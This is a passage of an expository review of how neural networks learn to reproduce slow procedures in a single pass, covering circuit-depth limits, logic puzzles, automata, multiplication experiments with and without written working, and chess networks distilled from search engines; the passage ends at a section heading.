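Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later showed, again under cryptographic assumptions, that being able to ask for the labels of chosen inputs doesn't make some richer classes any easier to learn. The learner also needs a way to infer the rule from the answers. An algorithm designed to find a parity can work out the whole secret from the labels of the n strings that contain a single 1. A network trained on those strings learns their labels, but no PAC guarantee covers its answers on other strings. The network's trainer has to find queries whose answers lead gradient descent to the general rule.

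### What one pass can represent

A student that answers in one forward pass has to find the rule during training and then carry it out within a fixed number of serial steps.

Theorists describe the limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n, with a number of gates polynomial in n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such circuits can simulate one pass of a transformer if the precision of its numbers grows at most logarithmically with n. Transformers have this limit because they are designed to do most of their computation in parallel, which lets them train quickly on large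 amounts of data.

TC⁰ contains parity, sorting, multiplication and division, so this theorem doesn't prevent a one-pass student from multiplying numbers of any length. But the theorem probably does rule out some tasks that a slow procedure does easily. One is checking a list of statements such as "if A and B, then C" for contradictions, which a program can do by drawing one conclusion after another. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that can be solved in polynomial time. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do this check in one pass for lists of every length.

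*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit for transformers that use numbers of fixed precision, as real computers do. In one pass, they can compute only functions in AC⁰, the class without majority gates, which provably doesn't contain parity. But a transformer that writes T tokens before its answer can imitate any circuit with T gates. The number of tokens has to grow faster than log n to take the transformer beyond AC⁰. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) similarly uses circuit depth to measure how much serial reasoning a system can do without writing any of it down.

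These results concern exact solutions for every input, but a student that is right 99 per cent of the time might be good enough. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate one pass can be on average. In its main example, a transformer reads a list of n rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 called the group A₅, and must give their combined effect. Keeping track of the result so far solves the task in n easy steps, while a balanced tree, which combines the rearrangements in pairs, takes about log n rounds. Fixed-depth circuits are conjectured to be unable to imitate such trees in general, though this was unproven when the paper was written in September 2026. If the conjecture holds, one pass does at most negligibly better than random guessing on long lists, however the transformer is trained.

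Their experiments show how depth matters at ordinary lengths. Small transformers were trained to give the correct running result at every position in one pass, so they had the information in the trace during training but could not write anything down at test time. The length they could handle grew with the number of layers.

| Layers | Rearrangements tracked correctly in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
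| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Students that wrote out the running result after every rearrangement were always right, even on the longest lists tested, which had 128 rearrangements. Those that wrote out only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance. So the limit still applies to a student that trains on the full trace if it has to answer immediately.

He and colleagues also tried another group of 60 elements, A₄ × Z₅, for which a fixed-depth circuit does exist. Without a written trace, the four-layer students were right on only a quarter of lists with 128 elements. A student would get the same accuracy by working out the part of the answer that depends on simple counts and guessing the rest. He and colleagues concluded that training had failed to find the circuit. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the circuit may need more than four layers. It does fit the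 theorems on parity, in which a network could represent a rule that gradient descent had no practical way of finding.

### From worst cases to trained networks

A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16 billion) functions. The formula for finite classes then gives about two trillion examples for an error of 1 per cent, but networks often learn with far fewer. Such bounds cover any learner that fits the data and any rule in the class, so they don't account for gradient descent's tendency to find some rules rather than others. A student may need far fewer answers than the bound suggests if gradient descent tends to find the rule behind the slow answers, but more answers from the same queries may not help if it tends to find a spurious shortcut that fits almost as well.

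The negative results also depend on the worst case. The class with the hidden bit string needs many answers because knowing some of the bits doesn't help a student predict the others. In long multiplication, by contrast, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a student can learn to predict it from a hundred combinations. The theorems don't establish where a search through chess moves would fall between these extremes. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the depth limits hold only for long enough inputs, so a large network may solve every instance anyone asks about.

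The results favouring traces assume that one rule from the class produced every token. People's written reasoning doesn't fit this assumption, because it leaves out steps and includes false starts. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, and Hanneke and colleagues leave problems with several correct outputs to future work. The theory also doesn't cover traces that explain an answer but don't show how anyone reached it.

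Failed experiments are also hard to interpret. The networks of Finzi and colleagues could not learn 48 steps of rule 30 from answers. The theorems don't settle whether a nine-layer network is too shallow to compute those steps in one pass, or whether suitable weights exist but gradient descent could not find them.

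## Small tasks with a known procedure: what does the student learn?

On a small artificial task, an experimenter can often find out why a student failed. The slow procedure is a few lines of code, so the experimenter can sometimes write down weights that carry it out, which shows that the network can represent it. The same code can label any test query, including kinds absent from training. It also lists every intermediate result, which the experimenter can look for inside the trained network. The tasks have no practical use and most of the networks are tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

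### Logic puzzles

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used puzzles like this one. Alice is happy and kind. Anyone happy and kind is calm, and anyone calm is rude. Is Alice rude? Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't matter, and up to four times as many rules. The answer is "true" if the adjective in the question follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. The slow procedure, forward chaining, adds every conclusion whose conditions already hold, then repeats with the enlarged list of facts. The puzzles needed at most six rounds.

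A transformer of fixed depth probably can't do this in one pass for lists of every length, but it can do six rounds. Zhang and colleagues constructed weights for BERT, a 12-layer language model, so that one layer reads the puzzle and later layers each carry out a round of forward chaining. With these weights, the network solved every puzzle that needed at most ten rounds.

They then trained BERT on puzzles and answers in the usual way. They generated the puzzles by two methods. One picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The other first picks at random which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind, and forward chaining solves them all. Each method supplied 560,000 puzzles, spread evenly over the number of rounds needed to solve them. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles that the trained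 networks got right.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules first | rules first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rules first | answers first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| answers first | answers first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| answers first | rules first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for supervised learning, which covers only new queries from the training distribution. But neither student can have learned forward chaining in general. Training on both kinds of puzzle together raised accuracy on the mixture to 95.6 per cent, even at six rounds. When Zhang and colleagues then changed the answers-first method slightly so that puzzles had more alternative proofs, accuracy at six rounds fell to 55.2 per cent.

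They attribute this to crude statistics of the puzzles that correlate with the answers. An extra rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Half of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules have that answer, compared with 93 per cent of those with 80 rules. A network can therefore use the number of rules as a spurious shortcut, answering better than chance without any reasoning.

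To test this, Zhang and colleagues discarded puzzles until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, at least up to 80 rules. On six-round puzzles, the original rules-first student scored 88.3 per cent on the balanced set, down from 95.5, so it had been using the count. A new student trained on the balanced set scored 68.1 per cent on answers-first puzzles, compared with 57.3 for the old one.

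This is good evidence that the rule count causes some of the errors. It is weaker evidence that such statistics cause all of them, because 68 per cent is still far below the 94 per cent that the new student scored on its own kind of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistics, such as the number of facts or the average length of a rule, and to combinations of them that nobody has thought of. They also argue that removing them all would take too many puzzles to be practical. For one typical value of the number of facts, balancing the answers takes at least 5.5 times as many puzzles. Balancing the average rule length as well takes 20 times as many, and adding the number of rules takes 56. It is also possible that the rules-first student had learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs, where its accuracy barely changed between the two kinds of puzzle,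 and relied on statistics for long ones.

### Machines with a few states

A student with a complete computational shortcut does not have this problem, because it gives the same answers as the slow procedure on every query. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) looked for these shortcuts in finite automata, the machines that Angluin's method learns. The slow procedure reads T symbols and makes T moves between states. Liu and colleagues count a network as a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T.

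A network can combine moves without knowing the state, even though each move acts on the result of the one before. For example, suppose a lift has floors 0, 1 and 2 and stays put when it can't go any further. "Down" takes it from those floors to 0, 0 and 1, and "up" takes it to 1, 2 and 2. "Down, then up" therefore takes it to 1, 1 and 2. One layer can work out a table of these results for every pair of neighbouring moves at once. Later layers combine the tables in pairs, like the balanced tree described earlier, so a single table covers 100 moves after seven layers. Each table has only as many entries as the machine has states, so the network needn't be very wide.

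Some machines allow even shallower networks. In the parity machine, every 1 flips the state and every 0 leaves it unchanged. A single transformer layer can simulate this machine, because attention can add up the 1s and the rest of the layer can work out whether the total is odd. Two layers are enough for a lift with any number of floors.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 machines. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. Training used at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers. Many runs went badly, though, and some lost accuracy as training continued.

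The solutions were also brittle. On parity, accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the one half used in training. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks counted the 1s and had learned which totals are odd only for totals that appeared in training. The errors did occur on unusual totals. If each of 100 symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 about 99.8 per cent of the time, so training on such sequences almost never includes one with a total of 80. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which process one symbol after another, remained perfectly accurate on these tests. So did transformers that wrote out the state after each symbol, with attention weighted towards recent symbols.

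A shortcut can be both computational and spurious. Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd is a correct method for parity, but a network that has learned the check only for totals between 35 and 65 is also using a spurious shortcut. Liu and colleagues describe such cases as computational shortcuts that the network has only partly learned.

These students also had more supervision than answer-only training provides, because their labels included the state after every symbol. When Liu and colleagues hid some of those states at random, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while recurrent networks still found one.

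### Multiplication in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Some networks suddenly begin to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, so they continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of 50,000 dollars, but the result was the same. Training on the written working also led to success on familiar sizes and failure on larger calculations.

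To see what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and looked at fragments of the graph, each made up of one result and everything that led to it. Fragments from problems the model got right had appeared in the training data much more often than fragments from problems it got wrong. They concluded that the model had matched pieces of calculations it had seen and had not learned the procedure. The correlation could have other explanations, since common fragments might also be easier. Stronger evidence comes from their test on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, where 82.3 per cent of the model's correct answers came after working that contained at least one mistake.

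The model had also learned correct rules for only part of the answer. It predicted the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit from their first digits. A student with these two rules can get the first and last digits of a long product right without being able to work out the digits in between.

These findings concern models from 2020 to 2023. GPT-4 at the time correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers in only 59 per cent of cases, which does not show how well current systems multiply.

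### Taking the steps away

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, combined trace training with immediate answers. They started with a student that wrote out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that the units came first. They then deleted the first token of the working from every training example and continued training, deleted the next token, and went on until only the question and answer were left. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had trained a network to predict the internal states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. That method reached 97 per cent accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10 per cent on five-digit ones.

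The table shows the percentage of products that GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, got completely right after three kinds of training. Each kind used 808,000 problems per size.

| Digits | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 29 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 × 7 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 × 9 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

The working for a 9 × 9 problem takes 246 tokens, so a 12-layer network can't be processing it one token per layer. Without writing it out, the student answered about 11 times as fast as a model that did. On 11 × 11 problems it needed some of the working, but with the rest removed it still got over 70 per cent right at four times the speed.

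Training was sensitive to the schedule for removing the working. It succeeded when Deng and colleagues removed 8 tokens per pass through the data but failed at 16. Removing tokens from the end of the working was much worse than removing them from the beginning. In one pair of runs that differed only in their random starting point, one student learned 9 × 9 multiplication and the other failed.

Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are the percentages of correct answers.

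| Model | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Removing the written steps helped every model, but never as much as keeping them, and Phi-3 gained only three points. A likely reason is that each word problem needs its own steps, whereas long multiplication always uses the same ones. Length can't be the obstacle, because the working for a typical word problem was only about 20 tokens.

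The failures in the answers-only column of the multiplication table can be avoided. MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters, trained on shorter and longer arithmetic problems without working and got 95 per cent of 4 × 4 products right and 90 per cent of 5 × 5 products. Deng and colleagues also mention work by Ruoqi Shen and others, who mixed easy and hard products and taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. A trainer who can label any query can add easier ones, which can partly make up for a missing trace.

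### Why gradual removal can work

Parity shows most clearly what gradually removing the trace does. Kim and Suzuki proved that training with approximate gradients fails to learn the parity of a large secret set of positions from answers alone. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning through Internalization* that a student can learn it by starting with the trace. The student first learns to write the running parity after each secret bit. The first entry is then removed, so the student has to give the parity of the first two secret bits directly. It already knows where the first one is, so it only needs to find the second. Each later stage adds one more position, until the student gives the parity of the whole set in one pass.

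Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for networks with several layers in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. They use Kim and Suzuki's trace of pairs and remove one level at a time, so a set of 64 positions takes 6 stages. Both proofs simplify the transformer and fix some of its parts in advance, but they show that gradient training can require a trace even when the finished student neither reads nor writes one.

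Tsilivis and colleagues also ran experiments on counters, machines that add each input to a running total and start again from 0 when they reach n. The students had to give the total after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Students trained on only the final total failed, while those that wrote out every total succeeded, even on sequences with unusually large or small sums. Gradually removing these written steps often produced students that were right on ordinary sequences, but far fewer of them passed the test with unusual sums. In runs with n = 3 and n = 4, accuracy on that test fell as more steps were removed.

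This looks like the weakness Liu and colleagues had found. Tsilivis and colleagues hypothesize that it arises because a student that doesn't write out the totals has to handle many inputs at once, and random training sequences contain few extreme combinations. A student that writes out the totals only ever adds two small numbers. They define internalization as giving the slow procedure's answer to every possible query in less time, and by that standard most of their students had not internalized the counters. They cite *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) for a similar failure to generalize in multi-step reasoning.

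Other details suggest that the students had replaced the steps with a parallel method. Removing the steps sometimes worked with a single layer, and for a fixed number of weights, wider networks did better than deeper ones. Counters with a prime n, such as 11 or 13, were harder than those with n = 14, 15 or 16. Unlike a counter for 13, a counter for 14 can be split into two smaller counters that run side by side, one for 2 and one for 7, though the written procedure doesn't use this split.

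A gradual schedule may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a single student on a mixture of examples with full, partial and no working, each with a hint about how much to write. The student could learn both to answer at once and to write out every step. Other researchers replace the deleted text with a few tokens of internal computation. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes this approach, and *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds training signals for the separate steps to make it more stable.

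### Inside a network that multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the same small network, with two layers and four attention heads, in two ways on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. When the intermediate steps were included at first and gradually removed, the network got every test problem right. When it was trained on answers alone, it got fewer than one per cent right, although about 81 per cent of its individual digits were correct. The first result shows that the network could represent the multiplication, so the failure must have come from training. A network with 12 layers and eight heads failed in the same way.

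The digits of a product can be written down from a running total for each column, including the carry from the previous column. In 47 × 86, the units column totals 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. The tens column totals 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, so the next digit is 4 and 8 carries over. The hundreds column totals 4 × 8 + 8 = 40, which gives the remaining digits of 4042.

Bai and colleagues tried to predict these totals from the numbers inside each network, using a simple linear formula. The formula was much more accurate for the successful network. They also worked out roughly how that network works. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, which makes information about the product of those digits available at that position in the text. In the second layer, the heads collect the products needed for the next digit of the answer.

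The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the last two digits and the first one. It eventually learned the hundreds digit too, but never the four digits between the hundreds digit and the first. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on 10 of the 16 products of individual digits once carries are included, and no small subset of them predicts it well. Bai and colleagues describe the result as a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help, although a very different set of weights would solve the problem.

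Bai and colleagues checked this explanation by training the network on the answer and also training two of its attention heads to predict the running total for each digit. The same two-layer network then got 99 per cent of problems right. They present this as success without chain-of-thought supervision, which is accurate in that the network never saw any written working. But the running totals are steps of the slow procedure, so the trainer still used part of the trace.

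A trace can also leave too much for its last step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that wrote out partial products and then had to add as many as nine of them at once. They scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, one model found all six partial products correctly but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

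### The layout of the digits

A result from October 2026 weakens the case that students need the trace for multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit by four-digit problems, with answers but no working. In the usual compact format, it got one per cent right. Adding only spaces between the digits raised this to 89, 80 and 78 per cent in three runs.

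Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the network a separate position in which to prepare each digit. In the compact format, the position that holds one digit must also predict the next. They have not tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation the additional positions allow. They ran the compact format only once, but the result agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding.

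The successful network appears to compute carries, although nobody had shown it any. At the space before each digit, its internal state lay on a ring, and the position on the ring corresponded to the size of the carry. Satariyan and colleagues then took two problems with the same column sum but different carries and copied the state at that space from one to the other. For one middle column, this changed the digit to the one implied by the new carry in up to 84 per cent of cases. Because the column sums matched, the state could hold either the carry or the running total, but both are steps of long multiplication. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as expected if the network had misjudged a carry by one. Answer-only training can thus lead a student to rediscover part of the procedure, provided that the format gives it a suitable position at which to compute it.

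Wei (2026) had already made a more radical case against the layout in March, in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Bai and colleagues had traced the difficulty to digits that depend on many distant parts of the query, but Wei argues that these long-range dependencies are a "mirage" created by writing the digits in a line. Wei instead puts two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. The contents then move diagonally towards the first column, where they are added and carried over to the next row. Every step involves only neighbouring cells.

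A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step of multiplication from examples with numbers of two to six bits. When it applied the rule repeatedly, it got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed on larger problems when they had to repeat the rule.

Wei's experiment is good evidence that multiplication is a simple procedure to learn and repeat, but it explains little about students that answer at once. The grid already contains every partial product, which is half the work. The network was trained on single steps of the procedure, never on final answers. It takes about n + 2 rounds to multiply two n-bit numbers, so it has learned the slow procedure and still has to run it. The network with spaces, by contrast, keeps the digits in a line and never writes out a carry.

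### Ordinary classifiers take shortcuts too

Researchers knew that networks could learn spurious shortcuts long before they trained any on chains of reasoning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples from ordinary classifiers. Some recognize cows on grass but not on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

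Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, since nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended rule. Answer-only training on logic puzzles is similar in that more than one rule fits the data, even when all the teacher's answers are correct.

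Zhang and colleagues think shortcuts in ordinary language datasets often come from how people collected the data, while the link between the number of rules and the answer is inherent in logic. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that many ordinary shortcuts also reflect real regularities. For example, cows do mostly stand on grass.

The earlier distinction between empirical and logical uncertainty gives a better contrast. When a scan leaves a doctor in doubt, the hospital's pneumonia rate is evidence about the diagnosis. But the number of rules in a logic puzzle adds no information about the answer once somebody has applied them all. So for a student trained on the answers of slow reasoning, there is always a better method than guessing from features like this, one that is right on every query where the teacher is right, although training may not find it.

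A known procedure also makes it easier for the trainer to find the student's failures. To expose the pneumonia network's flaw, researchers needed scans and diagnoses from other hospitals. Zhang and colleagues only had to change how they generated the puzzles and run forward chaining again. They could have added the failed puzzles to the training data just as easily, but their student had already trained on two kinds of puzzle and still failed on a third.

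## Chess and Go: distilling a search once, and in a loop

The hardest logic puzzles take six rounds of forward chaining, and a nine-digit multiplication takes a few hundred tokens of working. A chess engine, a program that searches through possible moves and replies, usually examines far more possibilities than that before it chooses a move. A table of answers could not replace the search, because almost every game soon reaches a new position. But researchers have trained networks to choose good moves without searching. Some use a finished engine to label positions, then train a student network on those labels once. Others use the student in the search, which then produces better labels for training the next student.

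### A student of Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, as a fixed teacher. They collected about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion of these estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce.

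The training was plain supervised learning. Each input was a position and a move, and the label was Stockfish's estimate, rounded to one of 128 levels. The data did not include the lines of play Stockfish had examined, so the networks trained only on its answers. The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers and went through the data between two and three times.

The student estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 30 forward passes. This uses some test-time compute, but the program never tries out the opponent's replies.

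| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9 |
| Student, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Student, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8 |

Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of d points predicts an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. The teacher leads the largest student by 412 points, so it should score about 91 per cent against it. The largest student failed to find the whole sequence of moves in 4.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the teacher in 0.2 per cent. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the student can't have memorized the solutions.

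The student took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, and the teacher took 1.5 seconds. By the break-even rule given earlier, the student would have to choose about 520 million moves to save as much time as it took to produce the labels alone. This comparison may overstate the student's advantage, since a much shorter search might match the student's strength. Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as impractically slow for tournaments with limited computing power.

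On Lichess, the largest student earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Its teacher, Stockfish, earned a Lichess rating of 2713 almost entirely against programs, so the student's higher rating against people doesn't mean that it surpassed Stockfish. The student's two ratings may differ partly because people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while programs play on and sometimes escape. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the student's games found support for this last explanation, since a single tactical blunder decided most of the games it lost to programs, but nobody measured how much each explanation contributes.

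### What the student lost

Some of the student's failures come from its labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such result as a 100 per cent chance of winning. In one game, the student could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five, because both had the top score. It also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans every turn, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it had been winning. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm the scores and choose among the student's five best moves whenever all five scored above 99 per cent. The student's results in complete games therefore include some help from Stockfish.

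Draws by repetition cause a similar problem. Players can draw a game if the same position occurs three times, but the student's input describes little more than the current board. Two games can reach the same board with different histories, and the best move may differ between them. More training can't fix this, because the input doesn't include the earlier positions.

The kind of label also made a difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with 9 million parameters on the value of each move, the value of each position, or the best move alone, using 40 million examples of each kind. The students trained on move values and position values were about equally strong, and both were roughly 250 Elo points above the student trained on best moves. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a label naming only the best move discards most of what the search found about the position. Hinton's students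 benefited from similar information about wrong answers, so a slow procedure can supply it too if its output contains more than a single answer. But the chess comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the student trained on best moves answers in one pass, while the other two score every legal option before choosing.

Another test varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 55, 41, 80, 81 and 80 per cent of the puzzles. The gain from 2 layers to 8 is consistent with the student needing serial steps to approximate a search. The dip at 4 layers suggests that single training runs are unreliable, and the lack of any gain beyond 16 suggests that depth was not the only limit. The deeper networks were also narrower, which may have hurt their performance.

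More search per label didn't help. Students solved 84.0 per cent of puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each label and 83.3 per cent when it had half a second. A small student probably can't use the finer judgements of a longer search, though a larger one might. The choice of positions mattered much more. Students solved 83 per cent of puzzles after training equally on all distinct positions, but only 50 per cent when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games. If a trainer can have any query labelled, choosing varied queries therefore helps a small student much more than searching longer for each label.

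### Look-ahead in a single pass

Stockfish's search has far too many steps for the student to carry out one by one in 16 layers, so it must be doing something else. It might apply many rules of thumb to the current board, or it might look a few moves ahead. The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine whose network normally guides a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer version of the network with the search turned off. Like the student trained on Stockfish's answers, this network had learned by supervised training on the results of searches, in this case by an earlier Leela network.

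Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the network's internal numbers for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the numbers for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent.

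They also found a more specific pathway. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In over 10 per cent of puzzles, setting only the weight that links the square of the third move to that of the first to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers could also predict the third move in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent when the same method was used on a network with random weights.

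These experiments are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, because they changed its internal numbers and observed the effect on its output. They cover only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance and varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. When the squares needed for one line were disturbed, the network often switched to another.

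A fixed number of layers favours considering such alternatives in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computation of a later Leela network into many simple features and identified the most important ones for each candidate move. On average, the sets for the top two moves overlapped by only about 7 per cent. The network therefore seems to assess candidates largely in parallel, whereas a search program can examine one line, return to the starting position and use the result to decide what to examine next.

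Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always determine its answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Jenner and colleagues' network would output if its later layers contributed nothing. In about 8,600 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was different. Jenner's tests still detected look-ahead in these positions. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats, the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

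They then ran the teacher, the search that had produced the training labels, on the same puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. The mistakes are therefore part of the amortization gap, the student's departures from its teacher, and better labels for other positions might not remove them. Sandmann and colleagues think the puzzle positions rarely arose in training, so a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games prevailed.

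Lin and colleagues report an example of the same weakness. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which had nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 92 per cent. Even the shallowest reliable search would have found the mate with or without that pawn. The network seems to combine partial look-ahead with rules of thumb that can outweigh it. Nobody has shown the same combination in the networks distilled from Stockfish, but Jenner and colleagues consider it possible because the largest of those networks is similar to Leela in design and strength.

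### Three queens and fifteen knights

If the student has learned a general method, it should cope with positions unlike those in its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with about 270 million parameters on the best moves in ChessBench. They first removed positions reachable only after a pawn turns into another piece, such as those with three white queens. They also let the network choose from all moves, legal or not, to see whether it had learned the rules.

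| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with extra promoted pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The low figure for starting positions is partly misleading, because a player often has several good opening moves, and the network chose one of Stockfish's top five 66 per cent of the time. But with many knights on the board, the network usually made legal moves and almost never found the best one. The rules evidently carried over better than the judgement of which moves are good. Even the few illegal moves in the puzzles with promoted pieces were attempts to move a piece that was shielding the network's own king, a mistake that shows up only when one considers the opponent's next move.

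Complete games from shuffled starting positions, known as Chess960, are a fairer test of judgement. In a tournament against a deliberately weakened Stockfish, the network placed between levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. Its Lichess rating hardly changed, however (1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that many opponents there also depend on familiar openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way from any start. The smallest of Ruoss's students dropped from 2054 on Lichess to 1539 in Chess960, although its opponents were programs. The student thus depends much more on habits learned from ordinary openings than a search that starts from the rules does.

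### Putting the student inside the search

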